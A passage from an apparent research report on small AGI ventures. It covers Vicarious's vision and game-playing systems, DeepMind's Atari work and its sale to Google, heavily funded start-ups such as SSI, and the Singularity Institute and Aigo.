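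The deep-learning baseline, a convolutional network (the standard type of neural network for images), reached 89.9%, well above RCN, but needed 2.3 million training images of actual CAPTCHA strings. The researchers reported a 50,000-fold difference in training data. Five examples of each upper- and lower-case letter would make 260 images, about 9,000 times fewer than 2.3 million, so the 50,000 figure presumably counts each character in a CAPTCHA separately.

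The convolutional network's accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers slightly increased the spacing between letters, while RCN continued to work. The convolutional network was the better choice for defeating a single type of CAPTCHA, but RCN was better evidence that a system could learn quickly and cope with change, which was what Vicarious cared about.

The 66.6% and the 90% of 2013 measure different things. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) explains that the lower figures come from one model that handled every style, and that a model tuned to a single style could still reach 90%. CAPTCHA designers had also made their tests harder since 2013, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

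CAPTCHAs were a poor test of whether needing less training data mattered, because a computer can generate as many labelled examples as needed. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes ordinary neural networks that were trained on such generated images and solved CAPTCHAs extremely well. These networks were also brittle, but improving the program that generated the images made them more robust. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* points out that Google and others had already retired text CAPTCHAs by the time the *Science* paper appeared, because computers could solve them.

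A test on text in real photographs was more informative, since labelled photographs are harder to produce. George's *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* reports that RCN outperformed deep networks on this test with 300 times less training data. The same model also separated overlapping objects, filled in hidden edges and drew new versions of a character, tasks that usually required separate networks.

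Outside researchers took the work seriously. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of vision research, credits RCN as the first vision algorithm to beat CAPTCHAs reliably under many kinds of distortion. Brenden Lake, who worked on similar problems at New York University, told Axios that the model captured some important structure in the letters. The publication therefore resolved most of the doubts raised in 2013. It did not support George's larger hope that solving vision would amount to general AI, since reading letters is a small part of vision. George told Axios that such systems needed much more work before they could do what deep learning already did well.

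### Schema Networks

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a second system, which learns how objects affect one another and uses this knowledge to plan. The researchers tested it on Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks.

The program represents each frame of the game as a list of entities with yes-or-no attributes, such as whether something is part of a brick or is at a certain position. A schema is a rule that predicts an attribute or a reward in the next frame if all of its conditions are met. One schema might be that the paddle moves left if the player presses left and there is no wall in the way. Several schemas can predict the same event, and any one of them is enough to cause it. If φ₁ to φₖ are the probabilities that each schema's conditions are met, then:

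P(event) = 1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₖ)

In these experiments each φ was either 0 or 1, so the event happened if at least one schema applied. An object stayed where it was if no schema predicted that it would move.

To learn the schemas, the program looks for a set of rules that minimises this total:

share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions in the rules

The constant C determines how strongly the program prefers simple rules. Checking every possible set of rules would take too long, so the program adds one rule at a time. Each new rule must predict some events that the earlier rules missed, without making any false predictions on the training data. The program then removes any conditions the rule does not need.

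The program plans backwards from a reward. It makes a rough list of the rewards it might be able to reach and picks the earliest. For the ball to hit a particular brick, it has to bounce off the paddle in a certain way, so the paddle has to be in a certain place, which requires certain moves now. If the program can't find a consistent sequence of moves, it tries another reward. It also looks for ways to avoid penalties.

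Kansky and colleagues compared this system with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method from DeepMind, which began in the same year as Vicarious. A3C learns which actions tend to earn points but does not build a model of how the game works. The researchers trained A3C on 200,000 frames of ordinary Breakout and the Schema Network on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. They then altered the game and measured the average score without any further training:

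| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, with object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Moving the paddle by a few pixels was enough to disrupt A3C's play, while the Schema Network scored about as well as it did on the ordinary game (36.3). The comparison favored A3C in one respect, because its scores are averages of the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's are averages of all five. However, Kansky and colleagues give no matching A3C score for the ordinary game, so the table does not show how much A3C's performance fell.

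Another experiment tested whether the program had learned what caused the rewards. Bricks of six colours added a point to the score and bricks of two colours subtracted one. The colours were mixed at random during training, but in the test all the bricks that added points were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the better version of A3C.

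These are strong results for transfer between similar games, but the problem suited the method. The altered games kept the same rules of motion, so a program that had learned those rules could in principle play all of them. Objects moved and collided in a fully predictable way, and the learning procedure requires identical situations in the training data to always lead to the same result, which is rarely true of the real world. Kansky and colleagues also supplied the entities directly, with 53 possible labels for parts of objects. They gave A3C similar information and it still did much worse, so the labels alone do not explain the gap. A complete system would have to find the objects itself, and the experiment did not use RCN or any other vision system for this.

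### Factory robots and the sale

The company had mentioned robotics as a possible use of its software as early as 2013. In 2015 Phoenix imagined robots that would clean up the Fukushima nuclear reactor or treat Ebola patients. Vicarious had taken money from Samsung and the industrial company ABB, which could use simpler products much sooner. When the *Science* paper appeared, George said in WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) that the company was applying its methods to robots, which must handle unfamiliar objects and benefit from learning with few examples.

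Vicarious continued to talk about general AI for some time. In Synced's *Vicarious.ai is Teaching Robots to See The World Like Humans* (2017), the founders were still confident that they were on the right path to it, and a company description on IT World Canada uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence for robots". Headlines collected in LittleSis' *Vicarious AI* show that by 2020 the trade press was covering Vicarious as a provider of "robots-as-a-service", meaning that customers pay for a robot's work without buying the robot. By 2022 the company called itself a "turnkey robotics solutions integrator", and its robots stacked pallets and picked and packed goods. Its main business was now the products that Phoenix had once regarded as a side effect.

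In April 2022 Alphabet's robotics software company, Intrinsic, announced that it was buying Vicarious. Phoenix joined Intrinsic with a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff, while George and a smaller group of researchers went to DeepMind. Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 293*, called the arrangement slightly strange. The companies did not publish a price, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's Intrinsic acquires robotic software firm Vicarious for undisclosed sum* (2022), so it is unclear whether the investors recovered their $250 million.

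Phoenix spent a year at Intrinsic and later became a partner at a venture capital firm, according to TEDAI's *Scott Phoenix*. In March 2026 Intrinsic moved from Alphabet into Google, which put both parts of Vicarious inside Google. Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi (2026) report in *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI* that the aim was to combine Intrinsic's work with DeepMind, the Gemini models and Google's cloud business to bring AI into factories and logistics faster.

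### Would more resources have helped?

Vicarious failed by its founders' own standard. It did not build human-level AI, and it gave up its independence six years before the earliest date Phoenix had set for building it. A more favourable reading is that the research was sound but the company lacked the resources to scale it up. The two 2017 papers support the claim that the research was sound. Both systems did what Vicarious said they did and had advantages over the deep learning of the time.

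The second half is harder to defend. Vicarious raised more money in about 12 years than Cyc cost in four decades. Its leaders also did not think a lack of computing power was holding AI back. *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (World Economic Forum, 2015) gives the company's view that the world already had "a tremendous amount of underutilized computational power" and that understanding intelligence was the harder task. Phoenix had criticised deep neural networks in 2013 for relying on brute force.

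The main obstacle seems to have been that Vicarious's methods were difficult to scale, however much money it had. Researchers had to design much of RCN's structure themselves. In 2020 George and colleagues admitted that learning complex models of this kind was still a significant challenge, and that it might require many more built-in assumptions than most researchers used. A deep network has few built-in assumptions, so a laboratory can often improve it by adding data and chips. With more money, Vicarious could have hired more people to look for the right assumptions, but they might not have found them.

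George and colleagues also predicted that unified models like theirs would win in the long run because they needed less data and generalised better. Clark's newsletter covered the sale in the same issue as Flamingo, a large DeepMind model that combines images and text. Given as few as four examples of a new task, Flamingo beat all earlier methods for learning from a few examples on each of the 16 tasks its researchers tried. It could learn from so few only because its components had already been trained on enormous amounts of data, so it was still far less efficient than a child. But it gave users with just four examples the flexibility that Vicarious had promised, even though it was the kind of system Phoenix had dismissed.

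George has continued working on RCN at DeepMind. The 2025 paper by George and colleagues uses RCN as a theory of the brain and proposes which layers of cells in the cortex carry out each step. The theory accounts for some visual illusions, such as contours that people see where none exist, and makes predictions that neuroscientists can test. RCN may turn out to be more useful for explaining the visual cortex than for building general AI.

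## DeepMind and later start-ups that raised very large sums

DeepMind is the clearest example of a small independent AGI venture that grew into a frontier laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in November 2010, the same year that Vicarious started in California. Google bought it in January 2014, when it had about 50 staff and had just published its first widely noticed result. Nearly all its other well-known work came after the sale. Since 2024, several start-ups with similarly small staffs have raised far more money than DeepMind did as an independent company.

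### The London start-up

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and then a game designer. He was lead programmer on *Theme Park*, a 1990s hit, and later ran his own studio, Elixir, which he closed in 2005 after several of its games flopped. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Hassabis had been friends with Suleyman since his school days. Their company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

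Hassabis presented his approach in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a Californian conference on the future of AI. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, he wanted to borrow the brain's general methods. One was replay. Studies suggested that the brain goes over its experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. He rejected symbolic AI, the approach behind Cyc, because he thought the mind was too subtle for anyone to write down its rules. He also rejected copying the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. Hawkins and George also looked to the brain for principles, but DeepMind did not tie itself to one theory of the cortex.

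Hassabis also went to the conference to speak briefly with its funder, the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that Hodson says DeepMind raised. MrWeb, a trade news site, also lists the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures as investors. The £2 million was probably only early funding, because fifty people at £50,000 each would have cost £2.5 million a year, and Hodson reports that the company still had plenty of cash when it sold.

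Google did not disclose what it paid for DeepMind. The games magazine MCV, in *Theme Park lead programmer sells AI start-up to Google for $400m*, put the price at about $400 million and the staff at around 50. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put the price at £400 million, then about $660 million. Hodson's figure is $600 million, or roughly $12 million per employee. The company had no major product, so Google was mainly paying for its researchers and their future work.

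### Learning Atari games from the screen

The best evidence of what DeepMind could do alone is a paper from December 2013, a month before the sale. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The program received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible joystick actions, but no description of objects in the game, such as balls or enemies.

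The network takes in the last four screens, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. For each possible action, it estimates a Q-value, which is the total reward the player can expect after taking that action and then playing as well as possible, with distant rewards counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it takes some actions at random so that it keeps trying alternatives. All its actions are random at the start of training, and one in ten is still random after a million frames.

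The first estimates are useless, but every move gives the program a way to improve them. After an action, it calculates a better target for the Q-value it has just used:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from the action, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the best action's value there. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network gave an action a value of 4. The action earns 1 point, and the best next action has an estimated value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the estimate was 1.5 too low, and training adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. Over many rounds, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier actions that made it possible, such as the paddle movement that sent the ball towards a brick.

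Researchers already knew that combining this kind of learning with neural networks could make the estimates grow without limit, and most of them had moved to simpler methods. Neural networks learn best from varied examples, but successive screens look almost the same. The program's actions also determine which scenes it trains on. If it usually moves left, it trains mostly on scenes from the left of the screen, which can reinforce a poor strategy.

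DeepMind's remedy was experience replay, a technique from the early 1990s that resembles the replay Hassabis had described in his talk. The program stored its last million frames and trained on random samples of 32, which mixed old and new experiences and let it learn from the same moment many times. Mnih and colleagues had no proof that training would always remain stable, but it did in all their experiments.

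| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues called its result on Beam Rider close to human, though its score was just over half the expert's. It did worst in games that require a long-term strategy, reaching only 6% of the human score on Seaquest. It also had much more practice than the expert, who had played each game for about two hours. The program trained for ten million frames, which take at least 46 hours to play at the console's normal speed.

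The table compares average scores with two earlier methods that used hand-made descriptions of the screen. Mnih and colleagues claimed a new record on only six of the seven games because another method, which evolved its networks, had scored 1,720 in its best game of Space Invaders, compared with 1,075 for DeepMind's best. A separate program located the objects on the screen for the evolved network, while DeepMind's network had to learn to detect them.

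The researchers used the same network design and almost the same settings for every game but trained a separate network for each, so the learning method was fairly general even though each network could play only one game. In later tests by Vicarious, moving the paddle a few pixels disrupted a related DeepMind program, which showed how narrow such a network could be. Keen Technologies, a later venture, has returned to Atari games to work on such weaknesses. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning and games, still calls the step from raw pixels to a strategy a major achievement. It adds that some Atari games stayed difficult for years and that no system succeeded on 57 of them until 2020.

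The experiments were also cheap enough for a small company. According to Mnih and colleagues, 50,000 updates to the network took about half an hour. Training on one game for ten million frames would have required between 2.5 million and 10 million updates, depending on whether the total includes the frames the program skipped. At that rate, training took roughly one to four days per game. Many other groups could have paid for the same amount of computing, so DeepMind's advantage at this stage was its choice of problem and method.

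### Why the founders sold

DeepMind was not in trouble when it sold to Google. Google had reportedly tried to buy it in 2012 and failed. Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund the research by designing games and was reluctant to give up the company. But Google could offer cash and computing power that DeepMind would not otherwise have had for years, if ever. Hassabis told City AM that the deal would "turbo-charge our mission".

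He was speaking publicly about a deal he had just signed, so he was bound to sound enthusiastic, but later accounts agree with him. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis presents the sale as a decision about money. Hassabis knew that whoever could afford to keep going would win the race, and the sale gave him a parent company with enormous profits.

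The founders also tried to keep control. DeepMind would stay in London and run as a separate unit. Hodson's anonymous sources describe a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would put any AGI technology under an ethics board that included all three founders. It's unclear how well this would have worked in a dispute with Google, which owned the company and paid for its research. The negotiations show that the founders didn't want to lose their independence, but accepted the loss because they thought the resources were worth more.

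### What Google's resources paid for

DeepMind began growing almost at once. By October 2014 it had acquired two more companies, made ten new hires and promised a substantial contribution to Oxford University, according to Robohub's *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups* (2014). Its 2017 accounts, which Hodson cites, show staff costs of £200 million and a loss of £282 million after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At that rate, the losses would exceed a purchase price of £400 million in about 17 months.

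By 2025 DeepMind had about 6,000 employees, around 120 times as many as when it was sold. Some of that growth came in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. In 2024 it made a profit of £174 million on revenue of £1.33 billion. But its revenue comes largely from other parts of Alphabet, so this profit depends on what the parent company agrees to pay and is weak evidence that DeepMind could support itself.

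The use of computing power grew too. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, about ten years earlier than experts had expected. The idea predated Google's involvement, as Hassabis had talked of such a program in 1997 and David Silver, who led the work, had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go in 2009. A successor, AlphaZero, became the world's strongest chess player after nine hours of playing against itself. To generate those practice games, DeepMind ran 5,000 of Google's own AI chips at once, for a total of 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

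Other projects needed this kind of support for longer. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, beat its competitors in 2018, and a later version won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind then helped build Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Axios reports that Gemini alarmed OpenAI enough for it to declare a "code red". A small company might have worked out the ideas behind AlphaFold, but it would have had trouble paying the team through years without revenue, and it could not have afforded to train Gemini.

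### How much DeepMind could have done alone

The Atari paper is strong evidence that a small independent venture can choose a productive direction before large companies do. DeepMind combined deep learning with reinforcement learning when many researchers considered the combination unreliable, and much of the field followed. DeepMind therefore did well if judged by whether outsiders used its work, but it did not build general AI while it was independent. One success among dozens of ventures is too little evidence to estimate how often such choices succeed.

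The case is also fairly good evidence that DeepMind needed a large company to go further. Making games would have been a poor substitute for Google's funding. Elixir had already struggled to make games that sold, and DeepMind would have needed a major hit every year to cover a loss of £282 million. It could perhaps have raised the money from investors, as later start-ups did, but few investors in 2014 were putting such sums into AI research with no product expected soon. Without Google, DeepMind would probably have continued to publish good research on a smaller scale.

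Money was not enough, however. Vicarious raised about $250 million but made much less progress than DeepMind. Google's resources were valuable to DeepMind partly because DeepMind had already chosen methods that improved with more data and chips.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, with wealthy donors and a promise to work for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment, because donations could not cover the computing it expected to need.

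### Safe Superintelligence

By the mid-2020s, investors were willing to give a new company the kind of resources that DeepMind had sold itself to get. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross founded in June 2024. Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2012 he had helped create AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular, and DeepMind used AlexNet's code for running networks on graphics chips in its Atari experiments. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

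SSI's stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, without selling other products first. Nvidia's (2026) announcement of a partnership with SSI describes this as "one goal and one product". The founders hoped a company without sales targets could concentrate on research and safety. Vicarious had asked its investors for similar patience but had much less money.

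Alphabet and Nvidia were shareholders in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. In July 2026 Nvidia made a much larger investment, which SSI said would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion and its valuation at $32 billion.

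The companies did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) estimates it at about $5 billion. This is hard to reconcile with a total of $7 billion, since CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that SSI had already raised more than $3 billion. Either Nvidia paid nearer $4 billion or the total is above $8 billion. Globes also expects SSI to spend much of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips. SSI would therefore have less freedom to spend the money than the total suggests, although it mostly wants chips.

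SSI has just over 50 employees, about as many as DeepMind had in 2014. It has raised more than ten times what Google paid for DeepMind, before adjusting for inflation. But it had not released a notable model or paper by July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, while DeepMind published its Atari paper after three years. Sutskever said that SSI now had research worth scaling up, and Nvidia invested after a rare look at that research. Nvidia's engineers are well placed to judge such work, but the company also profits when SSI buys its chips, so its investment is only moderate evidence that the research is worth scaling up.

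In late August an SSI investor, Gavin Baker, said that the company's first language model would arrive within days. Globes reports speculation that the model can keep learning while in use. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training, and it retains nothing from a document once the conversation ends, whereas SSI's model would supposedly change its weights as it reads. This would be an important advance if it worked without catastrophic forgetting. The reports relied mostly on unnamed experts and on a researcher who described trying an anonymous company's model, and no public release appears to have followed.

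### Other heavily funded start-ups

Yann LeCun, who had criticised Vicarious in 2013 for announcing a result without a paper, left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs. It raised about $1 billion in early 2026. LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. AMI Labs wants to build world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next and use the predictions to plan. This continues his published research at Meta, where his networks learned to predict a summary of a scene instead of every pixel. Those papers are evidence for the method, but he produced them with the resources of a very large company.

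Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, leads Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised at least $500 million. The start-up wants AI to do AI research, so that each system helps design a better one. Goertzel's group also proposed a cycle of self-improvement for its OmegaClaw agents, but without comparable funds for experiments.

David Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which has also raised about $1 billion. He wants to build a system that learns mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did, and less from text written by people. The rules of chess and Go define who has won, but most problems outside games have no such rule. Silver's company will have to find other ways to judge success before the method can work as broadly as he hopes.

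All three start-ups have leaders with strong research records, which makes the companies more credible than most new AGI ventures. But the leaders did that research elsewhere, and the size of the investments mainly reflects what investors expect.

### Small staffs and large computers

*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Levy welcomed Nvidia's investment by saying, "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer". This fairly describes why headcount has become a poor measure of an AI company's size. Once researchers have a method that improves with compute, they can train a much larger network by adding chips, without hiring in proportion.

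In older ventures, staff and money usually grew together. Cyc cost about $100,000 per person-year, so its headcount was a good guide to its budget. SSI has raised $7 billion, or about $140 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. At $1 million per employee per year, that would pay the whole staff for 140 years, so the company must intend to spend most of the money on computing.

Staff numbers can be a misleading guide to a venture's funding. Fitzgerald and colleagues put Vicarious in their class for 30 to 50 staff. SSI would fall just inside the next class up, yet it has raised about 28 times as much money. The limit of roughly a hundred staff for an independent AGI venture has the same weakness, since SSI is well under it.

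Headcount still matters in some ways, because fifty people can agree on a plan, change direction or keep a secret more easily than 6,000 can. But unlike a hobbyist with an ordinary computer, a company that needs billions of dollars and many advanced chips depends on investors and suppliers, who can ask what it is doing and refuse to provide more. A description of a venture's size should therefore include its capital and access to compute as well as its headcount.

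## Ventures built around one founder: the Singularity Institute, Aigo and GoodAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Peter Voss and Marek Rosa each started a venture around their own idea of how to build AGI, with far less money than SSI. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute turned to safety research after he decided his plan was dangerous. Voss's Aigo is still trying to build AGI. Rosa's GoodAI now works mainly on game characters and drones. None of the three has produced general AI, but another small company, Integral AI, announced in December 2025 that it had built the first "AGI-capable" model.

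### The plan for a seed AI

Yudkowsky was 20 when he published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), in which he proposed to write a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. Each version would be a better designer than the last, until the program was more intelligent than any human. He called this event the Singularity. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) might wipe out humanity first.

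He thought the best existing example of a seed AI was Lenat's EURISKO, which could invent new rules of thumb. A true mind seemed to him too complex for any single team to write, so he wanted volunteers to develop an open-source core. He expected companies to then improve this core because it would help their programmers find bugs. A nonprofit would employ one or two developers at first and a couple of dozen people later. He thought funding for a staff of this size would probably be enough if time were unlimited.

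The plan soon became much smaller. In May 2000, in an email headed *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". In July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then decided that a private team could write the seed AI with fewer resources, and dropped the idea of creating an industry. In January 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he told a mailing list that he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Another member asked where she could find the development plan and the budget.

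*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists the design's five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky's email *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) explains how the team would build them. The programmers would first get each part to work alone, then get all the parts to produce a single thought that the programmers had planned in advance. To do this, they might write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete it and put the program in a simulated world where the concept was useful, to see whether the program could form it again without help. Eventually the program would have to form the general concept of a number, which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

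Once the program could think in this way, it would start to rewrite itself. The remaining work would be more like teaching than programming, and would raise the program's design skill to the human level.

The institute made little progress on any of this. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute launched Flare, a programming language for the project, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. By then Yudkowsky no longer thought he was ready to write the AI.

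### Why Yudkowsky stopped

When Yudkowsky first planned to build an AI, in the late 1990s, he assumed that a mind far above the human level would be too intelligent to go wrong. By 2001 he saw safety as a problem the designers had to solve. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent. But he still treated safety as one part of the programming schedule. In the milestones email, he required the safety features to be structurally complete before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or became creative in modelling itself. He set this deadline because he could not rule out an early "hard takeoff", in which the program would improve itself past the human level with little further help.

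In late 2002 Yudkowsky looked back at his plans from 1997 and concluded that, if they had worked at all, they would have killed everyone. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) gives his reasons. He argues that so few possible AI designs would have a good outcome that a builder who doesn't know how to find one will almost certainly miss. He had known that he might be making a fundamental mistake and had found good arguments for going ahead anyway, but he now saw that those arguments did nothing to make the design safe. Likewise, it might be true, as people often reply, that a careful team would lose to a careless one, but the careful team's own AI could still kill people.

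Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on the essay that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that began with safety was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there was no point in finishing first if the outcome was bad. Legg's career fits his prediction, as DeepMind reached the frontier by building increasingly capable systems while the safety problem was still open. But this does not answer Yudkowsky's argument, which was about what happens if one of those systems has the wrong goals.

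A less friendly commenter complained that Yudkowsky had put himself in a position where nobody could test his ideas. This is a fair criticism of his claim to have a theory of general intelligence. The institute never built the seed AI, so its design was never tested, unlike those of Cyc and Webmind's AI Engine. It probably would not have worked, since larger teams with more years of programming failed to get their designs to learn on their own. The case is therefore only weak evidence about what a small group can build, but it does show that a founder can stop for reasons other than a lack of money or a technical failure.

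The institute itself turned away from building more slowly than its founder, as the mission statements that Timelines collected show:

| Years | Stated mission | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–06 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI | Design papers, Flare, early safety papers |
| 2007–09 | Develop safe, self-modifying AGI and foster a research community | Conferences, a grant for OpenCog |
| 2010–12 | Develop the theory of safe, self-improving AI | Conferences, outreach |
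| 2013–15 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | Mathematical research on safety |

Goertzel was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010 and led its work on OpenCog, so the institute was supporting an attempt to build AGI years after Yudkowsky had decided he wasn't ready to make one. In a later summary of its approach, the Singularity Institute argued that a treaty to restrict AI would be hard to enforce because the technology offered large benefits and competitive advantages. It therefore promoted AI with good motives that would remain stable as the AI improved itself. In 2013 the organisation changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and put most of its effort into the mathematics of this problem, though its mission still allowed it to build such an AI "as necessary".

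The institute did all this on a very small budget. In the winter of 2005–06 Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and five years later Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched them up to $125,000. In 2009 the institute reported that two former employees had stolen $118,803, about as much as either matching offer.

The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis approached Thiel about DeepMind. It may have done more to help build AGI by hosting that meeting than through its own designs. Its safety work reached more people than its designs did. In 2009 the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, mentioned friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

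### Aigo: one system for learning and reasoning

Before he worked on AI, Peter Voss took a business software company from a garage to a stock market listing in seven years. He then spent five years studying intelligence, including child psychology and the theory of knowledge. He published an outline of his design in 2002, the year he and others settled on the term AGI. He has since pursued that design through a series of companies, including AGi3 and now Aigo.

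That outline, *Essentials of general intelligence*, starts from the fact that the world contains far more detail than any system can use. A general AI therefore needs some control over what it examines and how closely. It also needs senses, so that its concepts refer to real things.

Aigo calls its current design an integrated neuro-symbolic architecture. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, often by connecting a network to a separate reasoning program. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss argues that learning, memory and reasoning should instead share one representation of everything the system knows, including its skills. For example, if someone tells such a system that Maria has moved to Madrid, it should compare this with what it already knows about her, resolve any conflict and use the new fact in its next answer. A monitoring process, which Voss calls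 metacognition, is supposed to control this learning.

The system learns mainly by matching, completing and generalising patterns, with some imitation and reinforcement learning. It does not use backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight in a neural network should change. Voss believes large language models cannot become AGI because they don't take in and check new knowledge while in use. Like OpenCog, his design has a shared store of knowledge, but it relies on a few simple mechanisms instead of the many complicated ones Goertzel combined.

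### The call-centre business and the return to AGI

According to Voss, an AGI prototype was impressive in several demonstrations in about 2019. The company then turned to call centres, where customers needed software that worked reliably right away, so the staff added many hand-written rules about language, logic and the client's business. Voss calls this the narrow AI trap and says he entered it knowingly.

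He puts the revenue from the commercial version at more than $100 million, about half of what Cyc cost in four decades. Most of that revenue, however, may have gone on serving customers. In late 2024 the company returned to pure AGI work and removed all the hand-written rules and specialised code from its commercial program. The call centres had kept the company in business, but much of what the staff had built for them was of no use for the original goal. Consulting had a similar effect on Goertzel's Novamente.

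Aigo had 12 staff when Voss described the project a little over a year later. About half, whom he calls AI psychologists, wrote lessons and tests for the system. The lessons roughly followed a child's development from the age of three. Voss reports that the system reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old after less than ten person-years, and that the team was moving on to a five-year-old's level. The finished version is supposed to run on a single ordinary computer and learn any mental task that an educated remote worker could learn, with no more help or time than that person would need.

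Voss says the team checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores. The comparison with a child is also hard to interpret, because Voss lists vision and understanding of other minds among the things his team still has to improve. A four-year-old can already recognise thousands of objects and has some idea of what other people know.

He sees no fundamental problem ahead. With about 50 more people, he expects to reach the adult level within 18 to 24 months, and he says the remaining challenges are all engineering. Fifty people would provide between 75 and 100 person-years of work in that time. At the $130,000 per person that Goertzel budgeted in 2010, this would cost $10 million to $13 million:

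50 × 1.5 × $130,000 = $9.75 million

50 × 2 × $130,000 = $13 million

Salaries have risen since 2010, but even several times this amount would be very little for building AGI when investors were giving SSI billions. Voss was still looking for a partner, which suggests that investors doubted his estimate. They could be wrong, but he has given outsiders little evidence to support it.

The company's history is a further reason for doubt. More than 20 years passed between the published outline and the latest return to AGI. Voss can reply that his staff spent much of that time on products. But he remembers the earlier AGI work as successful, and after it he still needed several times his present staff. Goertzel was similarly confident in 2010 that he mainly lacked programmers, and OpenCog later needed a nearly complete rewrite.

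The plan also depends on the system learning by reading, which Cyc never achieved. Voss's staff intend to teach the system until it can "hit the books" largely on its own. It would reach the level of a four-year-old before that step, so reaching that level would be only modest evidence that it could go on to teach itself.

### GoodAI and the school for machines

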